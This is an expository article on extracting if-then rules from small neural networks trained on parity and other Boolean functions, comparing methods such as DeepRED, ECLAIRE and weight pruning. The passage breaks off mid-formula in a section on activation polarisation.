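# Rule extraction from small neural networks trained on parity and other hard Boolean functions

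## Parity, Boolean rules and the ways of extracting them

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into if-then rules that people can read. A person can rarely tell from a network's many learned weights why a given input leads to a given answer, but a short list of rules would make the reason clear. The field dates from the late 1980s. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found that work surged in the 1990s, declined, and then revived as interest in interpretability returned. Most of the methods they found suit small, shallow networks.

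González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, trained a small network on the parity of eight bits (whether the number of 1s is odd) until it was right on all 256 possible inputs. They then extracted rules using only some of those inputs, and on the rest the rules were right half the time or less, no better than chance. Yet a year earlier Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, had used an earlier version of the same method to recover eight-bit parity perfectly from a network they had built by hand.

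### Boolean functions, rules and trees

A Boolean function takes a fixed number of bits, each 0 or 1, and returns one bit. Its truth table defines it completely by listing the output for every possible input. Each extra bit doubles the table, so three bits give 8 rows and eight bits give 256. Here are two functions of three bits. The first is 1 when bits 1 and 2 are both 1, or when bit 3 is 1. The second is parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. (With two bits, parity is the function known as exclusive or, XOR.)

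| Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | (1 AND 2) OR 3 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A condition is a single test, such as "bit 3 is 1". A rule joins conditions with AND. A rule set joins rules with OR, so it returns 1 if any of its rules holds. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, or DNF. The first function in the table needs two rules, "bit 1 is 1 AND bit 2 is 1" and "bit 3 is 1", with three conditions in total. Every Boolean function has a rule set, because one can write a separate rule for each row whose output is 1. For three-bit parity, this method gives the smallest possible rule set, which has four rules of three conditions each.

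Many extraction methods derive their rules from a decision tree, a classifier that tests one variable at a time and branches on the result until it reaches an answer. Each path from the top of the tree to an answer of 1 becomes a rule. C4.5, the standard program for growing such trees, works greedily. At each point it picks the test that best separates the 0s from the 1s, as measured by information gain, without evaluating how well pairs of tests would separate them.

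On the first function, C4.5 would start with bit 3, since all four rows where bit 3 is 1 have the output 1. The gain is about 0.55, compared with 0.05 for either of the other bits. C4.5 would then test bits 1 and 2 on the remaining four rows. One path through the finished tree is "bit 3 is 0 AND bit 1 is 1 AND bit 2 is 1". A clean-up step can delete the first condition, because a rule for "bit 3 is 1" already exists.

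### Why parity is hard

Flipping any one input bit changes the number of 1s by one, so it always changes the parity. In their 1986 work on training networks with hidden layers, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams said parity is difficult because the most similar inputs need different outputs. A learning method that relies on similar inputs having similar outputs will go wrong everywhere on parity.

Tesauro and Janssens (1988) point out in *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning* that no subset of fewer than n bits provides any information about the parity of n bits. If seven of eight bits are known, one value of the last bit makes the total odd and the other makes it even, so odd and even remain equally likely. In the table above, two of the four rows where bit 1 is 1 have parity 1 and two have parity 0, and the four rows where bit 1 is 0 split the same way. Every first test that C4.5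 could choose therefore has a gain of zero. When González (2017), in *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, ran C4.5 directly on the complete table for eight-bit parity, it grew no tree and returned a single default answer.

One might still hope to assemble parity from simpler pieces, each of which leaves out a bit. Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models*, show why adding such pieces together cannot work. Written as ordinary arithmetic, three-bit parity is

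x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃,

and the last term involves all three bits at once. To see that no other way of writing the function avoids this, give each row of the truth table a plus sign if it contains an even number of 0s and a minus sign if it contains an odd number. Then add up the outputs with those signs. Any function that ignores a bit must total zero, because its rows pair off: two rows that differ only in the ignored bit have the same output and opposite signs. A sum of such functions also totals zero. Parity totals 4.

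All this is true even though the instruction "count the 1s and report whether the number is odd" is very short. Rommens and colleagues use parity to illustrate that a short rule can still make every variable interact with every other.

The difficulty also shows in training. In 1988, Tesauro and Janssens trained networks on parity with two to eight bits using backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. The average run took 95 presentations of an input to learn two-bit parity and around 500,000 to learn eight-bit parity, though they thought the second figure accurate only to within 50 per cent. The number of presentations grew roughly fourfold with each added bit, but they called the evidence for that rate suggestive rather than conclusive.

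### A network that computes parity by counting

The networks in these experiments consist of units arranged in layers. A unit multiplies each value it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and squashes the total into a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. The result is the unit's activation. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. The simplest kind of unit has an activation of 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 if it does not. In rule extraction, "threshold" can also mean the cut-off in a condition such as "hidden unit 2 is above 0.5".

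With one layer of hidden units, as many as there are input bits, such a network can compute parity by counting. Every connection from an input bit to a hidden unit has the weight 1, so each hidden unit receives the number of 1s in the input. Hidden unit k has the threshold k − 0.5, and so it switches on when at least k inputs are 1. The output unit adds up the hidden activations with weights that alternate in sign: +1, −1, +1 and so on. For three bits this gives:

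| Number of 1s in the input | Unit 1 (at least 1) | Unit 2 (at least 2) | Unit 3 (all 3) | Unit 1 − unit 2 + unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the parity. A formula in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) explains the alternating signs. Any function that depends only on the number of 1s equals its value at zero plus a sum of terms, one for each k. Each term is the change in the function between k − 1 and k, multiplied by the result of the test "at least k inputs are 1" (1 if true, 0 if false). Parity rises by 1, falls by 1 and rises by 1 again as the count goes up, and those changes are the output weights.

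Minsky and Papert proved in the same paper, and again in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, that a single layer of detectors feeding a weighted sum can compute parity only if at least one detector depends on all the input bits. In 1986 Rumelhart and colleagues reported that backpropagation could train networks with hidden units to compute parity, and that the trained networks were counting networks of the kind just described.

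One of the four-bit networks that Rumelhart and colleagues trained roughly reversed the pattern in the table. The number of hidden units that came on equalled the number of 0s in the input, and that number alone determined which ones came on. Training can therefore produce an arrangement that a person can follow, at least in a network this small. This is somewhat encouraging for rule extraction, though they worked out what the hidden units were doing by looking at them, without an extraction program.

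### Extraction from the inside and from the outside

A decompositional method describes the hidden units layer by layer and then combines the descriptions. The counting network for three bits is small enough to do this by hand. The first step is to describe the output in terms of the hidden units. The output is 1 when unit 1 is on AND unit 2 is off, OR when unit 3 is on. The next step is to describe each hidden unit in terms of the input bits. Unit 1 is on when bit 1 is 1 OR bit 2 is 1 OR bit 3 is 1. Unit 2 is off when at least two of the bits are 0, which takes three rules, one for each pair of bits. Unit 3 is on when all three bits are 1. A set of rules for when a hidden unit is above or below its threshold is called an intermediate concept.

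The last step is substitution, which replaces each mention of a hidden unit with the rules for that unit until only input bits are left. "Unit 1 is on AND unit 2 is off" becomes nine combinations, because each of the two conditions has three rules. Six of them require some bit to be both 0 and 1, so they are deleted. Each of the remaining three requires one particular bit to be 1 and the other two to be 0. Together with the rule from unit 3, they form the four-rule set for three-bit parity.

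A pedagogical method uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Zilke and colleagues used a simple version as their baseline, training a C4.5 decision tree on the inputs and the network's outputs. Applied to the counting network, such a method has only the eight rows of the parity table to learn from, and C4.5 cannot find an input to split on first.

The intermediate concepts are much easier for C4.5 to learn. "At least two of the three bits are 1" is true in three of the four rows where bit 1 is 1, but in only one of the four where bit 1 is 0, so a split on bit 1 is informative. The hidden layer of a counting network in effect divides parity into concepts that a greedy tree can learn. This is the main attraction of decompositional methods for functions like parity, but it depends on the hidden units representing such concepts.

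There is also a mixed class, usually called eclectic, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues define as methods that examine the network's units but write their rules directly from input to output.

### Fidelity, accuracy and readability

Researchers want extracted rules to have fidelity, accuracy on unseen inputs and readability, and a rule set can have one without the others. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules agree with the network. Accuracy on unseen inputs is the share of correct answers on inputs that the extraction did not use. Readability is harder to define, so most researchers measure size instead, by counting the rules or the conditions in them.

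Suppose a network trained on eight-bit parity gets 10 of the 256 inputs wrong. Rules that reproduce its behaviour exactly have perfect fidelity but give the same 10 wrong answers, while rules that state parity correctly misdescribe the network on those 10 inputs. The first set is better for predicting what the network will do, and the second is better for learning about parity.

González and colleagues removed this complication by training every network until it made no errors, so a single figure measured agreement with both the network and the function. Their experiments still distinguished inputs that the extraction method had used from inputs that it had not. The latter were "unseen" only by the extraction method, since the network had trained on all of them.

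A two-bit case in González's thesis shows how far apart those two can be. When C4.5 is trained on three of the four rows of XOR (00 → 0, 01 → 1 and 10 → 1), it grows a tree that amounts to "bit 1 is 1 OR bit 2 is 1". The three rows fit both OR and XOR, so they give no sign that the tree is wrong on the fourth row, 11, where it returns 1 and XOR is 0.

A rule set can be correct and still be hard to read. Zilke and colleagues recovered a perfect rule set for eight-bit parity, but it contained 1,024 conditions, and they conceded that a reader might not call it comprehensible. The rule set was that long because the notation has no short way to write parity. Excessive length is a different problem from the one in the 2017 experiment, where the rules were wrong.

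### Why test on functions that are already known

With ordinary data, such as medical records, nobody knows the true rule, so if an extraction method returns a strange result, there is no way to tell whether it comes from the data, the network's training or the method. Researchers who choose a Boolean function in advance can compare the extracted rule with the true one. González and colleagues used twenty such functions, with six to fourteen input bits. They generated nineteen by joining random groups of bits with AND and OR, and the twentieth was eight-bit parity.

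Another advantage of such functions is that their truth tables are small, so one can train a network on every possible input and check the extracted rules on every input too. González and colleagues worry that, in rule extraction generally, a network's response to implausible inputs may mean nothing, so that rules which capture it are needlessly complicated. That worry does not apply here, because no input is implausible and the network has trained on them all.

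However, the known answer covers only the function as a whole, not what each hidden unit should compute. González remarks of another formula that the same final expression can be built from an unlimited number of intermediate concepts. A network can compute parity, for example, by counting the 1s, as above, or by taking the XOR of each pair of bits and combining the results in pairs until one bit is left. Zilke and colleagues built their network the second way, so they knew which intermediate concepts to expect. When a network has learned parity through training, errors in the final rules are easy to detect, but there is no known correct answer for checking the rules extracted from the hidden units.

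## The case that a network's layers hold a rule that can be read out

A network with hidden layers computes its output in stages, with later units using the intermediate results of earlier ones. If those results are simple enough, a decompositional method may find a rule that comparing inputs with outputs would not reveal. Zilke calls this a divide-and-conquer strategy in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, the master's thesis behind the DeepRED paper.

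Parity should benefit more than most functions from reading the layers. A greedy decision tree can't use the answers to 150 of the 256 eight-bit inputs to predict the other 106. But a hidden unit that depends on only two bits has four possible cases, and any sizeable sample contains each of them many times. A description of the unit that is right in those four cases is right for every input, including those not in the sample. Reading the layers should therefore make the search for rules easier and produce rules that hold beyond the examples used to find them.

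### Reading hidden units before DeepRED

The early methods extracted rules from the weights. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, count LiMin Fu's 1991 KT method among the first. KT separates a unit's inputs into those with positive and those with negative weights. It searches for sets of positive inputs that are enough to switch the unit on, and checks which negative inputs must be absent. It does this layer by layer, then rewrites the rules to remove the hidden units from them.

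Writing a rule for each smallest set of inputs that turns a unit on can produce too many rules. In an eight-bit counting network, for example, one unit comes on when at least four bits are 1. Any four bits are enough, so there are 70 smallest sets, and each becomes a rule. When the threshold is half the inputs, as it is here, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

In 1993, Towell and Shavlik addressed this by grouping inputs with similar weights, giving every input in a group the average weight, deleting the groups that had little effect and retraining the network. The resulting network fits rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold", and one such rule replaces all 70. Geng and colleagues estimate that the computation for this search grows roughly as the cube of the problem's size, whereas the computation for searching through subsets grows exponentially.

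CRED (Sato and Tsukimoto, 2001) replaces the search through weights with decision trees. It runs the training examples through the network, records each hidden unit's activation on each example, and uses C4.5 to grow a tree that predicts the output from those activations. A path through the tree might be "hidden unit 2 is above 0.5 AND hidden unit 1 is at most 0.6", with C4.5 choosing the cut-offs. CRED then grows a second tree for each of those conditions, predicting from the network's inputs whether the condition holds, and replaces the condition with the resulting rules. Lal and Mithal (2022) note in *NN2Rules* that CRED uses both the network and the training data, and that it can handle both continuous and discrete inputs. It can only handle one hidden layer.

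Zilke and colleagues extended CRED to any number of hidden layers and named the result DeepRED. DeepRED is easiest to follow on the network they built to test it.

### A parity network built by hand

Zilke reports that automatic training did not work for eight-bit parity, so Zilke set that network's weights by hand. The other test networks in the DeepRED study came from ordinary training. The parity network has seven layers, of 8, 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 2 units. The first layer holds the eight input bits, the last has one output unit for "odd" and one for "even", and the five layers between them contain 20 hidden units.

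The network consists of one small block repeated seven times. Each block computes the XOR of two values, a and b, using two units called "both" and "neither" and a third unit that is on when those two are off. A unit is on when its weighted sum is above zero.

| a | b | "Both": 7a + 7b − 10 | "Neither": −7a − 7b + 3 | XOR unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10, off | 3, on | off |
| 0 | 1 | −3, off | −4, off | on |
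| 1 | 0 | −3, off | −4, off | on |
| 1 | 1 | 4, on | −11, off | off |

Four blocks take the XOR of bits 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. Two more blocks combine those results in pairs to give the parities of the left and right halves of the input. The last block combines these two parities.

### DeepRED, step by step

DeepRED begins by running its examples through the network and recording the activation of every hidden unit. It then works backwards from the output.

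C4.5 first grows a tree that predicts the output "odd" from the last hidden layer. In the parity network that layer holds the "both" and "neither" units of the final block, and the tree yields a single rule for "odd": "both" is off AND "neither" is off. (DeepRED would write "off" as a numerical condition, such as "at most 0.5".)

Each condition in that rule now becomes a small learning problem of its own. For "'both' is off", DeepRED marks every example as true or false according to the recorded activation, and C4.5 grows a tree that predicts the mark from the layer before. That layer holds the parity of the left half and the parity of the right half. The tree gives two rules for "'both' is off":

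- the left half is even
- the left half is odd AND the right half is even

The second rule repeats the opposite of the first because the paths through a tree never overlap. For "'neither' is off" there are again two rules:

- the left half is odd
- the left half is even AND the right half is odd

DeepRED continues this way, growing a tree for each condition from the layer above that it has not already handled, until it reaches conditions on the input bits.

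DeepRED starts substituting only then, beginning at the output. The rule for "odd" requires "both" to be off and "neither" to be off. Each of these conditions has two rules, which gives four combinations. Two of them require one half to be odd and even at once, so DeepRED deletes them, along with any repeated conditions. The remaining rules are "left half even AND right half odd" and "left half odd AND right half even", which together describe what the block computes. DeepRED then replaces conditions such as "left half odd" with rules about the previous layer, cleans up again, and repeats this until it reaches the inputs. There are two rules in terms of the halves, eight in terms of the four pairs, and 128 in terms of the bits.

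As with the counting network, each hidden unit is easier for C4.5 to learn than parity itself. For example, if the left half is even, "both" cannot be on. On the complete truth table, the best first test in each of these trees has an information gain of about 0.31, compared with zero for a tree grown directly from the eight bits.

DeepRED takes a network apart into neurons, then learns what each one does from examples instead of reading its weights. In the slides for their conference talk, Zilke and colleagues describe the method as decompositional with respect to the neurons but pedagogical with respect to each neuron's behaviour.

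### What DeepRED recovered

Zilke and colleagues divided the 256 inputs into 150 for extraction and 106 for testing. They gave DeepRED 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the 150, and tried each amount with three settings for how early C4.5 should stop growing a tree. They ran the C4.5 baseline on the same examples with the same three settings.

The baseline never agreed with the network on more than half of the test inputs. DeepRED improved steadily with more examples. Its rules reached more than 90 per cent fidelity with 75 examples, about 29 per cent of the truth table, and matched the network on every test input with all 150. Since this network computes parity without error, the rules were also correct.

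This result is strong because the extraction did not use the 106 test inputs. No ordinary rule learner could have matched it from 150 examples, and Zilke and colleagues note that their baseline would have needed all 256. The comparison favours DeepRED in one respect. For each example, it received the activations of 20 hidden units as well as the eight bits and the answer, and the person who arranged those units knew that the function was parity.

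The perfect rule set has 1,024 conditions, with one eight-condition rule for each of the 128 odd rows of the truth table. Someone who read it without knowing what it was might well miss the pattern. The network compares the bits in pairs and then compares the results, which is what a person would want to know about it. DeepRED's intermediate concepts contain this information, but substitution removes them. Zilke saw this and suggested a variant that would use brackets in the final rules to keep the intermediate ones visible. The thesis leaves the variant for later work, partly because its rules would probably be longer and partly because each further layer would make them harder to follow.

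### Four inputs out of sixteen

For a four-bit network of the same design, Zilke and colleagues write that, in the best case, four of the sixteen possible inputs are enough to extract the rule: 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110.

| Input | Bits 1 and 2 | Bits 3 and 4 | XOR of bits 1 and 2 | XOR of bits 3 and 4 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 00 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1101 | 11 | 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
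| 1000 | 10 | 00 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0110 | 01 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Bits 1 and 2 take all four possible combinations in these rows, so the examples cover every possible input to the first block. Bits 3 and 4 do the same for the second block, and the two XOR results do the same for the final block. If DeepRED describes each block correctly on these rows, its descriptions are correct for every input, and the combined rules give the right answer on the twelve inputs that it never received.

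The number of examples needed does not have to grow with the network. In the eight-bit version, the inputs 00000000, 11011101, 01110110 and 10101011 also give every block, in all three stages, all four combinations of its two inputs. Four of the 256 possible examples would then be enough in principle.

In practice they would not be, as the four-bit case shows. In all four rows, bit 3 is the opposite of bit 1. The hidden unit that comes on when bits 3 and 4 are both 1 is on only for 0011 among these examples. "Bit 3 is 1 AND bit 4 is 1" picks out that row, but so does "bit 1 is 0 AND bit 2 is 0". C4.5 can split on any of the four bits, and nothing in the four rows favours the correct pair. All four bits have the same gain for the first split. If C4.5 splits on bits 1 and 2, the resulting rule is wrong for an input such as 1011.

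The demonstration assumes, though Zilke and colleagues do not say so, that the tree for each unit tests the inputs connected to that unit. Inspecting the weights would identify those inputs, since one unit, for example, has no connections from bits 1 and 2. DeepRED learns only from activations, so it needs enough examples to tell the relevant bits from the irrelevant ones. This probably explains much of why it did better with 150 examples than with 75, since even 75 normally include every combination of two bits many times.

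### Results on trained networks

The study's four other networks were trained, and their layers were much less helpful. Zilke and colleagues invented two of the tasks, artif-I and artif-II, so they would know the true rules. The other two tasks were recognising a letter and recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, both reduced to yes-or-no questions. They counted a run as aborted if it needed more than 10,000 megabytes of memory or 24 hours.

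| Network | Runs | Completed | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| artif-I | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| artif-II | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| Letter | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| MNIST | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Parity, built by hand | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, 46 per cent of the runs aborted. Every parity run finished, so all the failures came from the trained networks, where just over half the runs aborted. Every run that exhausted the memory did so during substitution, mostly while merging the first two sets of intermediate rules. In a hand-built block, four combinations shrink to two, but in a trained network the trees are larger and fewer of the combinations contradict themselves, so the number of rules multiplies from layer to layer. One MNIST run produced 275,104 rules and then ran out of time while checking their fidelity.

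The artif-II result fits the decompositional view least well. The task has five inputs, and an example belongs to the first class if x₁ = x₂, or if x₁ > x₂ and x₃ > 0.4, or if x₅ > 0.8. The input x₄ has no effect. The network classified 99 per cent of test examples correctly. Yet the baseline, which ignored the hidden layers, extracted rules that were both more accurate and more compact than DeepRED's. Zilke and colleagues write that the network's inner structure seemed for some reason to "confuse" DeepRED. They had expected the baseline to do well because the function suits decision trees, but the result still shows that going through the hidden layers can make the extracted rules worse. Giving DeepRED more examples also often lowered its fidelity on this network and on the letter network, which they could not explain either.

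Part of the explanation may be that errors add up. Each tree only approximates the unit it describes, and the next tree down approximates a condition taken from that approximation. Zilke warns that such errors can accumulate over several layers. A direct tree approximates only once, so when the function is easy for a direct tree, going layer by layer can add error and brings no benefit.

On artif-I, DeepRED produced four rules with twelve conditions and about 93 per cent fidelity, while a comparable baseline result had 35 rules, 265 conditions and about 92 per cent fidelity. Zilke and colleagues took this as a sign that DeepRED had used the network's hidden concepts. One of the true rules requires x₃ > x₄ and x₄ > x₅, and comparisons between continuous inputs are hard for a tree that tests one variable at a time. But none of DeepRED's four rules, which Zilke prints in the thesis, includes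 x₄ or x₅, because a preliminary step had removed both inputs as unimportant. The rules were short at least partly because they left out the comparison that was supposed to show the value of the hidden layers.

That leaves parity as the clearest success, but the parity network was the only one that had not been trained. Its design suits DeepRED. Each hidden unit depends on two units in the previous layer, so a modest sample covers all its cases. Each unit is also clearly on or off, and computes an AND-like function that C4.5 can learn greedily. The experiment shows that DeepRED can extract such a structure from a network that has it, but not that training would produce one.

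A network that a person can understand would not be enough, either. The counting network is easy to follow, but its hidden units test conditions such as whether at least four of the eight bits are 1, which depend on all eight bits. C4.5 can partly learn such a condition, but a tree grown from 150 examples would probably misclassify some of the remaining inputs, and substitution would then combine the errors of several such trees. DeepRED needed so few examples because its network handled the bits in pairs.

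### Parity in later work on layer-by-layer extraction

Later researchers tested methods of this kind on trained networks, with smaller parities. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, generated 1,000 examples, each with ten random inputs between 0 and 1. The correct answer is the XOR of the first two inputs after rounding, and the other eight are irrelevant, so the task is sparse parity with two relevant bits, but with continuous inputs. They trained a network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, which reached 96.6 per cent accuracy on test examples. They then compared four ways of extracting rules from it: a variant of DeepRED that uses C5.0, the successor to C4.5; REM-D, a more efficient descendant of DeepRED; ECLAIRE, their own new method; and a baseline, C5.0 trained on the network's answers.

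| Method | Fidelity | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| C5.0 on the network's answers | 53.0% | 1 (a default answer) |
| DeepRED variant | 88.1% | 9,150 |
| REM-D | 88.2% | 3,337 |
| ECLAIRE | 91.4% | 87 |

This result supports the decompositional view better than the hand-built network could, because nobody arranged these hidden units. All three methods that used them recovered most of an XOR that the baseline missed entirely. The rules themselves are less impressive. Four rules with two conditions each would cover both answers, but ECLAIRE, which produced the fewest, needed 87. The other two methods produced thousands, many of which tested irrelevant inputs, and the number of rules varied enormously between runs.

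Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the overly large rule sets from DeepRED and REM-D to substitution. Both methods replace each condition in a rule with a set of rules and then form every combination, so unnecessary rules from one tree multiply with those from the others. ECLAIRE avoids this by treating a rule about hidden units as a single item. It labels each example by whether the whole rule holds, then grows one tree to predict that label directly from the inputs, skipping the layers in between.

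ECLAIRE's shortcut is fast, but it gives up the step-by-step descent that made DeepRED succeed, and it would not help on the hand-built eight-bit network. In that network, the rule "'both' is off AND 'neither' is off" holds exactly when the parity is odd, so a tree that has to predict from the inputs whether the rule holds must solve the original parity problem. Rules from the earlier layers would not help either, because on the complete truth table no single unit in those layers carries any information about the final answer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not test ECLAIRE on longer parities.

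*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) grows C5.0 trees layer by layer down the network, much as DeepRED does. It keeps the rules about hidden units as a logic program instead of substituting them out, and a solver evaluates the program for each input. The program grows in proportion to the size of the network.

The worked example is a tiny network trained on two-bit XOR, with hidden layers of four and two units. C5.0 finds that one unit in the second hidden layer determines the answer. That unit depends on one unit in the first hidden layer, whose activation is 0.22 when neither bit is 1, 0.70 or 0.75 when one of them is, and 0.92 when both are. In effect, the first-layer unit counts the 1s. C5.0 splits its activation range into three parts. Low and high activations mean the XOR is 0, and middle ones mean it is 1. Here training produced a hidden unit whose meaning a decision tree could recover.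 But the extraction used all four possible inputs, so the example cannot show whether the rules would hold for unseen ones.

Trieu and Son also ran larger tests on data generated in the same way as in the ECLAIRE study. With two relevant bits, the network was 96.3 per cent accurate and their best rules 94 per cent. With three, the network was 91.9 per cent accurate and the rules 83.4 per cent, so the gap grew from about two percentage points to more than eight. A decision tree grown directly from the data with three relevant bits was 52.3 per cent accurate.

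On the two-bit data, though, their directly grown tree scored 84.4 per cent, while C5.0 in the ECLAIRE study had found nothing. Continuous inputs give a tree many possible cut-offs, and a chance irregularity at one of them can be enough to start a greedy search. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had also turned on a C5.0 option that discards seemingly unhelpful inputs before growing the tree, which may explain the difference. Either way, the advantage of reading the layers on two-bit XOR is smaller than the ECLAIRE figures suggest.

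Another reason not to compare these results with DeepRED's is that every combination of the relevant inputs will occur during extraction. After rounding, there are only four combinations in the two-bit task and eight in the three-bit task, and extraction uses hundreds of examples. The test examples are new only in their exact decimals and irrelevant inputs, whereas in the hand-built experiment DeepRED was tested on combinations of relevant bits it had never received.

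Other recent extractors have not been tested on parity. Geng and colleagues tested their method, NeuroLogic, on the Iris flower data, MNIST and ImageNet photographs. For each class, it finds the hidden units that are active for nearly all members of the class, traces them to the units in the preceding layer that contribute most, and turns those into on-or-off conditions. On an MNIST network with four layers of 256 units, its rules classified 89.4 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 97.6 per cent for the network. When Geng and colleagues tried DeepRED on the same network, it aborted every time.

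Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules derives its rules from the weights, without using any examples. For networks with categorical inputs, it works out exactly where each unit is active and what it computes there, so its complete rule list agrees with the network on every possible input. They confirmed this on four standard datasets, with hidden layers of six and three units. NN2Rules would also have to return a correct rule list for a trained network that computes eight-bit parity, though the list would need at least 128 rules for the odd inputs. They did not test this, and the papers that introduced NeuroLogic, ECLAIRE and xDNN(ASP) report no results for eight-bit parity.

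## The case that pruning and retraining make a network readable

DeepRED could extract rules from the hand-built parity network because no hidden unit had more than two incoming connections and every unit was clearly on or off. Ordinary training guarantees neither property. It starts with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, and the usual training objective does not favour using only a few of these connections, so one simple condition can end up spread over many weights. Hidden units also take values throughout their range. A unit whose activation is 0.3 on some inputs and 0.6 on others has no obvious "on" state, so a decision tree may need several cut-offs to describe it, and each cut-off adds an intermediate concept.

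Some researchers reshape a network before extracting rules from it. They delete the connections it can do without, push its hidden units towards the two ends of their range, and retrain it so that its answers stay right. They reason that many different networks compute the same function and some are much easier to read than others. The rules then describe the reshaped network, so they are good enough to recover the function but may not show how the original network computed it.

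### Setiono's pruning and splitting

Rudy Setiono developed much of this approach in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer. In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) used it to extract classification rules for databases, and argued that nobody could get concise rules from a fully connected network. González and colleagues start from two papers Setiono published in 1997, one on pruning and one on splitting hidden units.

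The preparation starts during training. Lu and colleagues add a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

ε₁ Σ cw² / (1 + cw²) + ε₂ Σ w²

The sums run over all the weights w, and ε₁, ε₂ and c are constants. Each fraction in the first sum is close to 0 for a tiny weight and levels off at 1 for a large one. Shrinking a large weight a little therefore barely reduces the first sum, which mainly pushes small weights to zero. The second sum keeps growing with the size of the weights, which stops the large ones from growing too much.

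Let w be the weight from an input to a hidden unit, and v the weight from that hidden unit to an output unit. The pruning algorithm then deletes the first connection if |v × w| is at most 4η₂ for every output unit, and the second if |v| is at most 4η₂. Here η₂ is an allowance for extra error. If the trained network's outputs are all within η₁ of their targets, η₂ must be less than 0.5 − η₁.

The limit is 4η₂ because the slope of the output unit's squashing function is never more than 1/4. Deleting w changes the hidden unit's weighted sum by at most |w|, since the inputs lie between 0 and 1. The hidden activation also changes by at most |w|, the output unit's weighted sum by at most |v × w|, and the output by at most a quarter of |v × w|, which is no more than η₂. The output therefore stays within 0.5 of its target, and the answer stays correct. With η₁ = 0.3 and η₂ = 0.1, for example, a connection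 with a weight of 0.5 can be deleted if the hidden unit's outgoing weight is 0.6, because the product is 0.3 and the limit is 0.4.

This guarantee covers a single deletion, but the algorithm removes every connection that passes the test and then retrains the network. If no connection passes, it removes the input connection with the smallest product. It stops when retraining can no longer restore acceptable accuracy, and returns to the last acceptable weights.

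Some hidden units still have many inputs after pruning, and Setiono's second 1997 method splits them. It first groups the unit's activations into as few clusters as the network's accuracy allows. It then replaces the unit with one new unit per cluster and makes these the outputs of a small network, with a new hidden layer between them and the inputs. It trains and prunes this small network, then repeats the process until every unit has only a few inputs. The network becomes deeper wherever a unit is too complicated to describe in one step. According to González, the method produced fewer rules than C4.5, and they were more accurate.

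### Deleting connections evenly

Setiono's test does not carry over directly to a network with several hidden layers, where a connection near the input affects the output along many paths. González and colleagues devised weight sparseness pruning, which does not use the size of the weights. It tries deleting each connection once, retrains the network, and keeps or reverses the deletion based on the resulting accuracy.

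The method also needs an order in which to try deleting connections. In the thesis, González cites a 1997 comparison by Thimm and Fiesler, who found that five ways of choosing the next connection worked about equally well. If the order makes little difference to how well the pruned network performs, it can be chosen for another reason, and González chooses it to spread the deletions evenly. For each remaining connection between two units, the method counts the connections it has already deleted from the first unit to the next layer and into the second unit from the previous layer. It then tries deleting the connection with the lowest count.

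Suppose a network has 6 input bits and 12 units in the first hidden layer, with 72 connections between them. Once the method has deleted the connection from bit 1 to unit 1, the other 11 connections from bit 1 and the other 5 into unit 1 each have a count of one. The remaining 55 have a count of zero, so the method next tries to delete one of those within this layer. It aims to leave no unit connected to most of the units in the layer before or after it, as in the hand-built parity network that prompted the idea.

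After each deletion, the method retrains the network for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and then measures its accuracy. Some deletions cause a steep drop from which the network later recovers, so if the accuracy is too low, the method retrains it in further sets of 1,000 epochs. It stops at a fixed limit or after several sets in a row without improvement. It then restores the connection and the earlier weights and never tries to remove that connection again, because González and colleagues had noticed that a connection that could not be removed at first could rarely be removed later.

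The retrained network may be at most 1 per cent less accurate than the original. González chose this limit because it allowed far more deletions than a limit of zero, while raising it to 2 per cent allowed few more. The limit applies to the whole process, so errors can't build up with each deletion. It is stricter for small functions. A six-bit truth table has 64 rows, so one wrong row exceeds the limit and the pruned network still has to get every row right. With fourteen bits, it may get 163 of the 16,384 rows wrong.

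### Pushing units to the ends of their range

The second procedure, activation polarisation, deals with half-active units. The hidden units in these networks have activations between −1 and 1. For each unit, González and colleagues take the absolute value of its activation on every example and call the average ρ̂. A unit that is always at one end or the other has an average close to 1, whichever end it is at. They want this average to be ρ = 0.99, and penalise the difference with

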